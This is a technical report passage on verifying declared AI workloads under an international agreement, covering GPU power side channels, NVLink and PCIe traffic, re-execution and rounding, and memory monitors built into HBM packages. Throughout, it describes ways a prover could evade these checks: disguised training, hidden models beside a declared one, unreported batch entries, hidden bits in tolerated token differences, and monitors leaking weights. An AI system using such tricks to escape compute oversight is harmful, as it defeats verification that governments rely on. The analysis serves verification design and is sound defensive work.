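A verifier may be able to tell what type of job is running without reading the contents of the memory traffic. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested this on one NVIDIA H200, the successor to the H100. They used the plug-in card version, which receives power through a cable. They put a Rogowski probe, a flexible coil that senses changes in current, around the cable's supply wires and sampled it 10 million times a second. The probe measured the whole card, so its signal included the HBM but did not separate it from the processor.

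The 930 five-second recordings covered training, finished models generating output, and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. The 17 language models had between 4 billion and 21 billion weights. A classifier sorted the recordings into these three groups with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. Training made up 55% of the recordings, so always guessing "training" would have scored 55%.

The best clue was the optimizer update, the part of a training step that adjusts the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory bandwidth to limit this part, so the arithmetic circuits are less busy and the card's total power briefly drops. A sensor on the HBM rails would probably show a burst of activity instead. Measuring both might make the update harder to disguise, although their experiment did not test this.

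They also tested the classifier on four ways of disguising training as ordinary use of a model, including breaking the update into pieces and mixing training with decoy work. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, in each case after being trained on the other three. The fourth combined decoy work with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and the classifier caught it 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the drop in power specifically raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

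*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) partially replicates Gargiulo and Kulp's work. A classifier built to their design and fitted to 300 new recordings scored 0.933 on a measure that gives each type of work equal weight, compared with 0.955 for the original. The newer study also tests a detector that learns without examples of training, evasion or non-AI work. This could be useful because a verifier cannot collect examples of every trick a prover might invent.

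These results are more encouraging than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they thought it would be difficult to classify work from power use against a determined state. But the conditions were favourable. Every training recording in Gargiulo and Kulp's collection contained at least one complete optimizer update, and the newer study's detection rates exclude recordings with only part of a step. A large training run with steps longer than five seconds would need longer recordings. It would also involve thousands of accelerators, each doing a fraction of the work, which neither accuracy figure covers.

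False alarms could be a problem too. A day contains 17,280 five-second periods, so a 1% error rate would produce about 173 false alarms a day for each accelerator running a permitted model. The verifier would have to combine results from many periods before accusing anyone, and this helps less if the same innocent program causes the same error every time.

Power readings take up little storage space. The classifier lost little accuracy when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one sample in 256, or about 39,000 samples per second. At two bytes per sample, a 1 TB drive would hold almost five months of readings from one accelerator.

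A verifier could use fewer sensors by measuring a whole server or building, but would then have to separate the accelerators' power from that of the CPUs, fans and other equipment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tries to detect the repeating rhythm of training steps in the power use of an entire data centre. Its power traces come from a mathematical model, not measurements, so they show less about real facilities than Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment shows about a single card.

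### The reachable signals compared

The rates below are for one accelerator unless the table gives another unit. The HBM bus is included for comparison.

| Signal | H100 generation | Vera Rubin | What it carries | Who controls the specification | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM bus | About 3 TB/s | 22 TB/s | Weights, cache and other working data | JEDEC (public standard) | Sealed inside the package |
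| CPU link | 128 GB/s over PCIe | 1.8 TB/s over NVLink-C2C, shared by two GPUs | Kernels, commands, inputs, outputs and weights as they load | PCI-SIG for PCIe, NVIDIA for NVLink-C2C | Optional encryption; no slot on NVLink-C2C |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3.6 TB/s | Partial results and gradients passing between accelerators | NVIDIA | Speed, secrecy of the protocol, and optional encryption from Blackwell onwards |
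| Server network | Up to 50 GB/s per ConnectX-7 card | 0.4 TB/s | Data passing between servers or racks | Mostly open standards | Operators' custom systems, encryption and data volume |
| Data-centre edge | Depends on the site | Depends on the site | Users' questions, answers and files entering or leaving | Mostly open standards | Encryption, hidden messages and storage of the originals |
| Supply current | About 39,000 samples per second were enough on an H200 | No comparable test | Level and rhythm of activity, without contents | Board and server makers | Sensor access, false alarms and disguised workloads |

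## How much of an AI workload stays hidden without memory traffic?

How much stays hidden depends on how the prover arranges the work. When a model fits in one accelerator, almost nothing it computes crosses a link that a monitor can tap. Splitting the model over several accelerators exposes some intermediate results, and training a large model exposes far more.

### One token, counted in bytes

Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights, 80 layers and a hidden size of 8,192, which means that 8,192 numbers represent each token as it passes between layers. Suppose each weight takes one byte, and one accelerator with 80 GB of HBM generates a token for one user in a conversation short enough to ignore the key-value cache. The accelerator reads every weight once and keeps none on the die for the next token.

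About 70 GB crosses the HBM bus for each token. At 3 TB per second this takes 23 milliseconds, so the accelerator can generate about 43 tokens per second. Each token leaves over PCIe as an identification number, typically four bytes long. The CPU also sends commands to start the kernels, but these contain no weights or intermediate results. In one second, a PCIe tap would capture about 172 bytes of output, while 3 TB would cross the memory bus.

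If eight accelerators share the model through tensor parallelism, each holds an eighth of every layer and reads 8.75 GB per token. Each computes only part of a layer's result, so the eight have to add their parts together. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) counts two of these exchanges, called all-reduces, in every layer. Each one combines 8,192 two-byte numbers, or 16 KB, so the 160 exchanges total 2.6 MB per token. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) gives 128 KB per exchange for a 70-billion-weight model serving eight users, which is also 16 KB per user. The 2.6 MB total omits two small exchanges at the beginning and end of the model.

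If the accelerators pass their partial sums around a ring, each of P accelerators sends 2(P − 1)/P times the size of the result, according to *KernelSight-LM* (2026). For eight accelerators the factor is 1.75, so each sends 4.6 MB per token for 2.6 MB of results. If the NVLink switches add the partial sums instead, each accelerator sends only 2.6 MB. Memory traffic is therefore between 1,900 and 3,300 times as large as what each accelerator sends over NVLink.

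The prover can reduce its link traffic further by giving each accelerator ten whole layers (pipeline parallelism). Data then cross NVLink only when one accelerator hands over to the next. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) finds that in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, each handover is twice the size of one all-reduce, which would be 32 KB for this model. Inference would be slower, because with a single user the accelerators have to work one after another.

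### Batches, long conversations and prompts

Operators usually serve many users at once. The accelerators read the weights once per step for the whole batch, but each user adds a key-value cache to the memory traffic and another 16 KB to every all-reduce. In a worked example for a model of this size, *How fast can an LLM go?* puts the cache at 164 KB per token. With 64 users averaging 1,536 tokens each, the caches add 16.1 GB to the memory traffic, and the link traffic is 64 times what it is for one user.

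Long conversations have the opposite effect because the accelerators re-read a larger cache at every step but exchange no more data. Processing prompts sends the most data over the links. As *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026) explains, the accelerators process all of a prompt's tokens together, so a prompt of 2,000 tokens makes each all-reduce 2,000 times as large as it would be for a single token.

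The table applies these figures to the 70-billion-weight model on eight accelerators. It assumes ring all-reduces, except in the pipeline row.

| Work done in one step | HBM reads per accelerator | Sent over NVLink per accelerator | HBM bytes per NVLink byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, one user, short conversation | 8.75 GB | 4.6 MB | 1,900 |
| The same, with pipeline parallelism | 8.75 GB | 32 KB | 270,000 |
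| One token, one user, 128,000-token conversation | 11.4 GB | 4.6 MB | 2,500 |
| One token each for 64 users, 1,536-token conversations | 10.8 GB | 294 MB | 37 |
| One token each for 64 users, 32,000-token conversations | 50.7 GB | 294 MB | 170 |
| Processing one 2,000-token prompt | At least 8.75 GB | 9.2 GB | About 1 |

Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. This reduces memory traffic less for a batch than for a single user, because different tokens use different experts. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) gives a formula for the effect. If each token uses one expert in 32, and tokens are routed to experts evenly and independently, a batch of 64 tokens will use about 87% of the experts (1 − (31/32)⁶⁴).

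### Training has to use the links

A large training run cannot stay inside one package. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, including the gradient and the optimizer's running averages. For 70 billion weights this comes to 1.12 TB, so the job needs at least fourteen 80 GB accelerators, without counting intermediate results. Time is an even tighter limit, because one accelerator performing 400 trillion operations per second would need about 8,000 years for a run of 10²⁶ operations.

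*RPEG* (2026), a system for training reasoning models, divides the traffic between accelerators into all-reduces within layers, handovers between groups of layers, and gradient exchange. Only the gradient exchange disappears when a model is generating text rather than training.

Suppose many groups of eight accelerators each train the 70-billion-weight model on different text. Each accelerator holds gradients for 8.75 billion weights, which occupy 17.5 GB at two bytes each. To combine them with the other groups' gradients by the ring method, it must send almost 35 GB per step. It also sends the same 4.6 MB per token as before while the model makes its predictions. If a group processes 100,000 tokens per step, that adds 459 GB per accelerator, and computing the gradients adds a similar amount.

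Someone tapping the traffic between accelerators could miss most of it and still recognise the pattern, because it repeats at every training step. Training methods that exchange less data would weaken the signal, but the accelerators would still have to combine their results.

### What could run unseen in one package

Erdil points out that separate copies of a model don't need to communicate during inference once each request has reached one of them. A prover with 10,000 accelerators could therefore run 10,000 copies of a model that fits in 80 GB, one on each, without sending any traffic over NVLink.

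Suppose the declared model takes up 70 GB of an accelerator's memory, and a second model with eight billion one-byte weights fits beside it. Loading the second model over PCIe would take an eighth of a second, and a monitor that recorded 10 milliseconds in every 86 seconds would have less than a 0.2% chance of capturing any of the transfer. A tap that hashed all the traffic would have a record of the transfer, and the memory-filling check could expose the second model while it was in HBM. But once loaded, the second model could run for months, using the links only to receive instructions and return results, with a 1,000-token answer taking up only 4 KB.

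The hidden model could, for example, write training text for another model. The prover could also train a small model in the package, although at 16 bytes per weight, fewer than five billion weights fit in 80 GB. Baker and colleagues warn that a program can generate its training data internally and encode the trained weights in harmless-looking output, so inspecting what enters and leaves the package might not reveal the training.

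A prover might not need a second model. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) considers unreported batch entries, which are extra requests that the declared model processes alongside those of real users. An extra request with a 1,536-token conversation adds 252 MB of reads to the 70 GB of weights that the accelerator reads anyway, an increase of 0.36%. The accelerator often has spare arithmetic capacity too. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) estimates that when an A100 runs a seven-billion-weight model without batching, at a target of one token every 100 milliseconds, its arithmetic units are idle for over 90% of each step.

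If the model is split across GPUs by tensor parallelism, someone tapping NVLink could count the requests in a batch, because each request adds 16 KB to every all-reduce. A model that runs in a single package sends no such messages to measure.

### Re-running what the taps recorded

A verifier might recover some of the missing information by re-running a sample of the logged kernels on secured chips, as in the protocol of Baker and colleagues already outlined for PCIe. Inspectors also have to check that the accelerators have no other way to exchange much data.

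The unsolved part is how to use the kernels, the other logged data and the prover's declaration to establish that the accelerators ran the declared code and nothing else. Baker and colleagues suggest two methods. The verifier could start with the declared code, work out which kernels and data it should produce, and look for them in the logs. This might require both parties to trust the compiler, the program that turns code into kernels. Or the verifier could start with the logged kernels and try to reconstruct the code. The prover could help by sending specially formatted information to the taps as the job runs.

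Without the memory traffic, a workload is harder to verify. When a model runs in a single package, most kernels read their input from HBM, where an earlier kernel wrote it, so the taps never record it. The verifier would have to repeat the whole calculation from the prompt to the token. If eight accelerators share the model by tensor parallelism, the taps can record intermediate results at 160 points per token, and the verifier could check a small part of the calculation between two of those points.

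Even a successful re-run may not prove that the prover did the work as declared. Baker and colleagues distinguish "faithfulness", meaning that the declared program really produces the claimed result, from "uniqueness", meaning that the prover could not feasibly have made the declaration without running that program. A re-run tests only faithfulness. For example, a prover could submit "training" code that ignores the gradients and overwrites the weights with values hidden in the training data. A re-run would reproduce the claimed weights even though the code does no training.

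A prover could also join segments of different training runs and present them as one run. Each segment would pass the test, and only the joins would be wrong. If one of 10,000 segments contained a join and the verifier re-ran 100 at random, the verifier would have a 1% chance of finding the join. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that need little computation on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights, and requiring the training data to be in a verifiably random order. Researchers have tested these defences only to a limited extent.

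### Getting the same answer twice

Re-running a model on the same input can give a different output, because computers round the result of each addition. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and, occasionally, the next token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which a large model received the same input 1,000 times, with no randomness in its choice of tokens, and gave 80 different outputs.

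The method tolerates small differences between the prover's tokens and the verifier's. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and most serving software adds a random number, derived from a "seed", to each score and then picks the token with the highest total. If the prover discloses the seed, the verifier can calculate the same random numbers. The verifier then runs the whole answer through its own copy of the model and measures how far each of the prover's tokens scored below the verifier's first choice. It can process all the tokens at once, which often gives three to five times the throughput of generating them.

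More than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the declared model from a version with its weights compressed to four bits. A variant that compares intermediate results needed only two tokens, but it cannot show that the model generated the text, because a prover could run text from any source through the model and submit the matching intermediate results.

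The tolerance for small differences also leaves room for hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a prover could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. In a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each generating 2,000 tokens per second, that would be 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every GPU runs at full capacity and that the prover controls every output.

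Cankaya shows that a verifier can often demand an exact match instead. On rented NVIDIA GPUs, with standard software and no special settings, repeated runs matched bit for bit under the same conditions. The exceptions were a few kernels for compressed weights, which add up partial results in whatever order they arrive. The prover would have to record the type of GPU, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model was split and the batch size at each step.

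The verifier doesn't need to trust an accelerator to check the prover's calculations. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU on an ordinary CPU, and compared it with real GPUs on a model with four billion weights. In one test with 4,000 tokens, all 71 million intermediate numbers from an attention block matched exactly. The prover doesn't need to store all these numbers, because a hash of one late result is enough to check the calculations that led to it.

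Imitating a GPU is slow, but the verifier needs to do it only for a sample of answers. Cankaya considers 3,200 answers from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, with an average of 6,000 tokens per answer, including the prompt. The arithmetic alone would take about three server CPUs a day. Imitating the GPU's rounding as well would raise that to at least 30 CPUs.

Cankaya tested only inference. Training software is more likely than inference software to use kernels that add numbers in an unpredictable order, although developers of frontier models already prefer repeatable alternatives. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) covers fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. In its scheme, the provider records the intermediate results at the boundaries between blocks of layers, and the client recomputes selected blocks in a trusted execution environment. A verifier that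 did not trust such environments could use its own secured machine instead.

All these methods require the verifier's machine to hold the model weights and the users' text, so the prover would want to supervise it closely. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private data, would remove that requirement. But according to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), the most efficient earlier system takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a standard server takes to process the input. Such systems also prove a simplified version of the model's arithmetic rather than exactly what the accelerator ran.

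### Declared work and everything else

Re-execution can confirm the work the prover declared, but it doesn't show that the accelerators did nothing else. Rounding gives a partial check on unreported batch entries, because changing the batch size usually changes the last digits of the results. A prover that declared 64 requests and ran 70 might therefore fail an exact comparison.

However, Cankaya found that some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, could give identical results, and that the differences disappeared for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. The content of the other requests never affected the results. A prover might therefore declare the true batch size and later substitute innocent requests for the hidden ones, unless it had to commit to the whole batch in advance. Some newer software, including DeepSeek's, gives the same result for any batch size, which makes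 answers easier to reproduce but removes this evidence. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose rounding depends on batch size.

The verifier could also check whether the declared work accounts for all of the accelerator's time, but the prover could blame any gaps on ordinary inefficiency. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured GPUs serving one user with models of seven to eight billion weights. The H100 achieved only 27% of its peak memory bandwidth, compared with 81% for the much slower L4. A prover with more efficient software than it admitted to could use the time saved for hidden work.

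Power measurements help because they also cover undeclared work. The detector in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* learns only from idle time and permitted inference. It found all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But if the prover secretly ran training while the verifier made the reference recording, the detector could later mistake training for permitted work. The experiments also tested hidden training, not hidden inference, which would look much more like the declared job.

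A power reading also cannot confirm that the declared work took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that the prover controls the data, number formats and clock speed, all of which affect how much power a given calculation uses. It therefore assumes that the declared work ran and leaves the proof to methods such as re-execution. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a combination of re-execution, power and network measurements, on-chip mechanisms, cameras and inspectors to be sufficient, with shutdown as a last resort. They leave open whether off-chip methods can verify every chip that lacks its own security features.

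### What memory traffic would not show

A monitor with access to the HBM bus would detect the second model in the earlier example if it could read the data and was watching the right channels. It would still miss intermediate results that stay on the die, such as FlashAttention's, and recomputing them would cause the same rounding problems as any other re-run.

A model small enough to fit in a chip's cache could run with almost no traffic on the memory bus. An H100's 50 MB cache could hold 50 million one-byte weights, which is tiny for a language model. But caches are growing, and *Cache-Resident LLM Inference in GB-Scale Last-Level Caches* (2026) studies processors with enough cache to hold much larger models. A memory monitor would record traffic while such a model loaded, but very little while it ran.

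The amount of traffic is also a poor measure of how many calculations the accelerator performs, because the bus carries only data. Generating one token takes about two operations per weight, or 140 billion for the 70-billion-weight model. By Erdil's formula, an H100 could serve a batch of roughly 300 short requests before arithmetic took longer than reading the weights. The same 70 GB of weight traffic could therefore accompany anything from 140 billion to 42 trillion operations. To tell these cases apart, the monitor would have to find each request's separate caches and intermediate results.

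A prover can hide a large model from a memory monitor by spreading it over enough chips to keep the weights in on-die caches, but this would increase traffic on the links between chips. A model with 70 GB of weights would need 1,400 H100s, which would have to exchange intermediate results for every token.

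## Could a memory monitor be built into the package?

Engineers could put a monitor on the HBM bus if they designed it into the package before assembly. The monitor could go in the base die of each HBM stack, in the silicon interposer, or on the accelerator die beside the memory controllers. Each place gives a different view of the traffic and depends on a different manufacturer.

| Place | Traffic within reach | Who makes the part today |
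|---|---|---|
| Base die of each stack | All reads and writes to one stack, and the contents of its memory cells | Memory makers, often with an outside chip factory |
| Silicon interposer or bridge | Signals between the accelerator die and the stacks that the silicon connects | Packaging companies such as TSMC and Intel |
| Accelerator die, at the memory controllers | All stacks together, and which part of the chip made each request | A chip factory, to the accelerator company's design |

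### The base die becomes a logic chip

All data going to or from an HBM stack's memory cells pass through its base die. Until recently, this die had little room for extra circuits because memory makers built it with the same process as the DRAM dies above it, which is good for packing in storage cells but poor for fast logic. With HBM4, they have begun to build it with the logic processes used to make processors.

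SK hynix made its own base dies through HBM3E and now uses TSMC's 12-nanometre-class process, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs Intel for HBM4E Base Dies* (2026). Samsung uses its own 4-nanometre process. Micron makes its HBM4 base dies itself but is likely to turn to TSMC for HBM4E, the next version. (The nanometre figure is a label for a generation of technology, and a smaller one means more transistors in the same area.)

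Samsung has already used the extra room for a programmable test engine. Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026) explain in *ISSCC 2026* that the test engine in Samsung's HBM3E could run only a few fixed patterns. The one in its HBM4 can issue any sequence of the standard memory commands at full interface speed. Samsung built it to find faults, and it generates its own traffic instead of observing the accelerator's. But it shows that a base die can hold a programmable circuit that operates the memory without the accelerator's help. A monitor would need much the same circuit, plus a connection to the commands and data arriving from the accelerator.

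A monitor might add little to the cost of the memory. TrendForce cites an estimate that a TSMC base die for HBM4 costs three to four times as much as one of SK hynix's DRAM dies, so in a stack with twelve DRAM dies, the base die would account for roughly 23% of the total die cost. If a monitor enlarged the base die by 5%, and its cost rose in proportion, the dies would cost about 1% more. Heat may be a tighter limit, because heat from the base die has to escape upwards through the DRAM. Siemens warns that hotspots in the logic are already a problem in HBM3E and that HBM4 makes them worse.

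### NVHBM puts the memory controller in the stack

Some companies are also moving the memory controller, which normally sits on the accelerator die, into the base die. The chip designer Marvell announced such a design in December 2024, with Micron, Samsung and SK hynix as partners, according to TechRadar. A year later, TrendForce (2025) reported that TSMC's custom base die for HBM4E, built on a 3-nanometre-class process, would also contain memory controllers.

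NVIDIA followed on 26 August 2026 with NVHBM, a base die that it designs and memory makers build. Amazon's chip division, Annapurna Labs, is the first outside company to work with it, and NVIDIA says its own future GPUs will use the same technology. NVIDIA promises up to 30% more bandwidth, 15% lower memory power and up to 25% more room for computing circuits on the accelerator die than with standard HBM4E. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) is cautious about these figures because HBM4E is not yet shipping and NVIDIA has not disclosed its baseline. It considers only one claim checkable, a memory interface up to 67% smaller in area, which follows from having fewer connections.

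In this design, the accelerator sends a read request across the interposer, and the controller in the base die works out the bank, row and column and issues the "activate", "read" and "precharge" commands. A monitor placed just before the controller would receive every request to that stack, with its address and data. The accelerator could not bypass the monitor, because the vertical wires to the DRAM dies end in the base die. The monitor could also hold requests back, as in Petrie and Aarne's interlock.

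NVHBM makes the signals on the interposer harder to interpret because it replaces the wide JEDEC bus with NVIDIA's own narrower link, which the public standard doesn't describe. Each wire also has to run faster. If the number of data wires fell by two-thirds from HBM4's 2,048 and the bandwidth stayed the same, each would carry 24 gigabits per second instead of 8. Anyone building a monitor into the interposer would need faster receivers and NVIDIA's specification.

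With standard HBM, the memory maker supplies the base die, the accelerator company supplies the controller, and a public standard governs the connection between them. NVHBM removes this useful division of labour because one company designs both the base die and the controller. This makes the base die less independent of the accelerator's designer, although NVHBM also makes it a better place to observe memory traffic.

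### The 2025 case for monitoring inside HBM

Petrie and Aarne argued in April 2025 that HBM would be a promising place for monitoring logic if memory makers added processors to it. Such a processor would have direct access to the workload's data and could take snapshots and recompute a random fraction of the accelerator's results. All leading accelerators need HBM, and few companies can make it. Petrie and Aarne also expected a monitor in HBM to be easier to transfer between types of accelerator than one in most other components.

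Custom base dies weaken that last point, because a monitor designed for one company's base die may not fit another's. A common design such as NVHBM could partly restore it. If several memory makers build the same base die for both NVIDIA's GPUs and Amazon's accelerators, one monitor could serve both.

The processors Petrie and Aarne had in mind come from research on processing in memory, which does some arithmetic inside the stack to avoid moving data. These processors could help a monitor, but could also hide work from it. If a DRAM die multiplies two numbers beside the cells that store them, neither number has to cross the interposer or even reach the base die. A monitor in the base die would record the command to multiply but not the numbers, which it would have to read from the cells.

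A base die also handles only its own stack. Accelerators generally spread neighbouring addresses over all their stacks to use the full bandwidth, so each monitor would receive scattered pieces of every matrix. The monitors would need a shared clock and a map of how the accelerator distributes its addresses. If the accelerator encrypted its data before sending it to the stacks, the monitors would also need the key.

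### A silicon interposer with circuits of its own

An ordinary silicon interposer contains only wiring, but an active interposer also has transistors, so it can receive, check and forward signals. In *2.5D Root of Trust*, Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2020) use an active interposer to build a secure computer from chiplets, small dies that can come from different suppliers. They trust only the interposer and assume that the chiplets contain malicious circuits.

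Their design puts a "transaction monitor" in front of each shared memory. It handles a request as follows:

1. The interposer labels the request with the number of the processor core that sent it. The chiplet cannot change this label, because the circuit that adds it is in the interposer.
2. The monitor compares the label, the address and the type of access with a list of permissions.
3. For writes, it can also check the data against forbidden values, such as a secret key that should never appear in shared memory.
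4. If a rule allows the request, the monitor passes it on. Otherwise it drops the request, returns an error and alerts a trusted processor in the interposer.

In one simulation, a core had permission to write to the addresses on either side of another core's stored result. When the first core tried to overwrite that result, the monitor blocked the request and the data stayed intact.

A treaty monitor would need to help a verifier learn what the accelerator is calculating, whereas permissions only specify which core may use which address. It would still be worth putting the monitor in the same position as the permission checks, because an untrusted chip can then reach the memory only through circuits that someone else made.

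Nabeel and colleagues compared their design with a version that had the same active interposer but no security features. The features raised power use by 13% and lengthened the slowest signal path by 1.1%, without enlarging any die. These figures come from a simulated design with 64 small Arm cores, not a manufactured chip. The slowest path takes 9.83 nanoseconds, which limits the clock to about 100 MHz. At that speed, a monitor that checked one 32-bit word per cycle would handle 0.4 GB per second, about a five-thousandth of what one HBM4 stack can carry.

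These monitors also miss some secret communication between chiplets, because it breaks no memory permission. *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (Chacon, Mandal and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates one such channel. Before a core writes to an address, it notifies other cores so that they can discard their old copies. A spy program can encode a message in its choice of addresses, and a malicious circuit on another chiplet can read it from the notifications. In simulation this channel carried up to 4.22 megabits per second. The paper proposes adding a second kind of checker to the interposer, which examines the notifications and keeps them from chiplets that aren't permitted to access the address.

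*2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026), a review that covers both designs, puts the average slowdown from these checkers at about 4%. That figure comes from simulations of general-purpose programs on a 64-core RISC-V processor, so it is a poor guide to the slowdown on an accelerator with HBM. The slowdown there could be larger, because programs that often miss the cache slow down more, and a language model reads nearly all its weights from memory for every token. But a GPU keeps many memory requests in progress at once, so a delay of a few clock cycles on each may slow it only a little.

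The main attraction of an active interposer is that an older factory can make it. Williams and colleagues think 65- or 90-nanometre technology is sufficient and that commissioning a fully trusted domestic factory is realistic. But none of these studies tests whether such an old process could receive and resend all of an HBM4 stack's signals without using too much power.

Many new packages also lack a full silicon interposer. In 2024, TSMC began producing a type that joins the dies with several small silicon bridges instead. In such a package, a monitor would have to go in each bridge that connects an HBM stack. Nabeel and colleagues point out that a small active chip of this kind would cost less than a full-sized active interposer, so this approach could save money.

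Active silicon already lies under some commercial accelerators. AMD's MI300 has four active interposer segments of about 200 square millimetres each, according to the newsletter FundaAI. But AMD designs those segments itself to improve its product, whereas a verifier would want a part from someone else.

### Beside the accelerator's memory controllers

A circuit on the accelerator die could collect traffic for all the stacks in one place, before the controllers divide it among the stacks. It could also record which part of the chip made each request and, with a few more connections, follow data that stay in the on-die cache. No other position gives access to as much information. This placement suits standard HBM best, because NVHBM moves the controllers off the accelerator die.

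The monitor would depend completely on the accelerator's designer, who decides which wires lead to it. Nabeel and colleagues describe an earlier proposal, by Valamehr and co-authors, to stack a monitoring chip on top of an ordinary processor. The processor had to include special connections so the monitor could observe it. Valamehr's team acknowledged that tampering with those connections could make the scheme fail entirely, even if the monitoring chip was trustworthy.

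A separate monitoring chiplet beside the accelerator die would have the same weakness if it received only a copy of the traffic, because the accelerator could leave some of the traffic out of the copy. Placing the chiplet in the path between the accelerator and its memory would solve this problem. But Petrie and Aarne note that there is little space there and that the layout affects memory latency, the delay before data arrive. The chiplet would also have to pass on terabytes of data per second.

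### Sampling inside the package

A monitor anywhere in the package couldn't export all the data it receives. An HBM4 stack at its standard rate moves 2,048 GB per second, but a PCIe link like the H100's can carry only 64 GB per second out of the package. The monitor would therefore have to reduce the data inside the package.

Hashing all the traffic would take a lot of circuitry. A simple circuit for SHA-256, a common hash function, needs 64 steps to process 64 bytes. At one step per cycle and a billion cycles per second, it handles 1 GB per second, so one stack would need about 2,000 such circuits. The hashes would also be hard to check. The order of memory requests varies slightly from run to run, so even an honest prover could not reproduce the same stream.

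It would be more practical to sample the contents of the memory and count the accesses. A monitor in the base die of a 36 GB stack could work like this:

1. Once a second, at a moment the accelerator cannot predict, the monitor reads a randomly chosen megabyte directly from the DRAM. This takes about half a microsecond at full speed.
2. It hashes that megabyte, which takes one SHA-256 circuit about a millisecond.
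3. It stores the hash with the address and the time, in a record of 48 bytes.
4. It also counts how often the accelerator reads and writes each megabyte of the stack, which takes 36,000 counters.
5. At regular intervals it signs the records and a summary of the counts with a secret key, and sends them out.

The sampling would use about half a millionth of the stack's bandwidth. The counting is harder because, if each access moves 32 bytes, as in HBM2E, a stack can receive 64 billion requests per second, or two billion on each of its 32 channels. The counters would have to work in parallel, but they would need only the addresses.

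Suppose a prover hides a model with eight billion one-byte weights in an accelerator with eight such stacks. Each stack would hold about 1 GB of the model, or one thirty-sixth of the stack's capacity. Together the eight monitors would take 200 samples in 25 seconds, and the chance that every sample missed the hidden model would be about 0.4%. Unlike a read over PCIe, the samples would not depend on the accelerator's responses.

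The verifier would still have to interpret the hashes, so the prover would have to produce matching data at an audit. This is easy for an approved model's weights if the prover has declared where they were in memory. For a key-value cache, the prover would have to save the original or reproduce it exactly by re-running the work. The prover might also claim that an unexplained block was left over from an earlier job, so an agreement could require it to fill unused memory with known values. The counts would provide a separate check, because the number of passes over the weights should match the number of steps the prover declares.

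The base die has no network connection, so its records might have to leave through the accelerator. The signature would prevent the accelerator from altering them, and a missing record would be a warning. Petrie and Aarne raise another precaution for a similar scheme, in which devices authenticate a secret random selection of network messages. The cryptographic circuits should run all the time, because an attacker who could detect when they were active might work out which messages the devices would check.

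The prover, for its part, would worry that the monitors could leak its model weights. Each monitor would send out only about 4 MB of records per day, but the monitors on 10,000 accelerators with eight stacks each would send 330 GB per day in total. Hashes make up two-thirds of that. If malicious monitors replaced the hashes with pieces of a model, they could smuggle out 140 GB of weights in about 15 hours. Before releasing any hashes, the prover would have to compare enough of them with its own data to rule this out.

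### Does a built-in monitor lose its independence?

Verifiers want a separate module because both parties can vet it without trusting the accelerator's maker. A monitor inside the package gives up some of that advantage, because the accelerator's designer would have to connect it and the packaging company would have to install it. If either were working for the prover, it could weaken the monitor or give the accelerator memory that the monitor did not cover. It could also copy the monitor's secret key and use it to sign false records for accelerators that had no monitor.

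How much this matters depends on who makes the accelerators. If a country buys them from a company the verifier trusts, the verifier has to worry mainly about the owner, and a built-in monitor is safer than one in a slot. The owner can't unplug it, and Petrie and Aarne expect that altering a circuit on the chip would take advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam. If the monitor is part of the accelerator die, nobody can divert chips from the supply chain before the monitor is added. But in a treaty between two countries that each make their own accelerators, each would rely on a monitor made by the other's industry.

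Having a different factory make the monitor could restore some independence. This suits an active interposer or bridge best, because many factories can produce 65- or 90-nanometre chips, while far fewer can make a base die on a 3-nanometre process. Using several suppliers would help against a single dishonest factory, but not against a flaw in a design that all the factories share, as they would with NVHBM. TrendForce reports that SK hynix is considering Intel as a second source of base dies.

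Nabeel and colleagues also require trusted assembly, because a good interposer doesn't help if someone leaves it out or connects the memory another way. In their scheme, only the buyer of the computer has to trust the factory. With two rival states, both would have to supervise how the monitor is made and how the package is assembled, which is a lot to ask of companies that closely guard their packaging methods.

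Inspectors could instead dismantle a random sample of finished accelerators. The TechInsights study of Micron's HBM3E covered the packaging and connections, but checking every circuit in a base die against a published design would be much harder. Baker and colleagues say that comparing a scanned chip with its design files still needs research. The check would be easier on a 65- or 90-nanometre chip because its features are large.

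The monitor's position affects how much the inspectors have to check. If it is in the base die, they can examine that die and confirm that the package contains no other memory. They do not need to trace the accelerator's internal wiring, because every request to the stack passes through the base die. If the monitor is on the accelerator die, which is one of the most complex chips in production, they would have to establish that no hidden path bypasses it.

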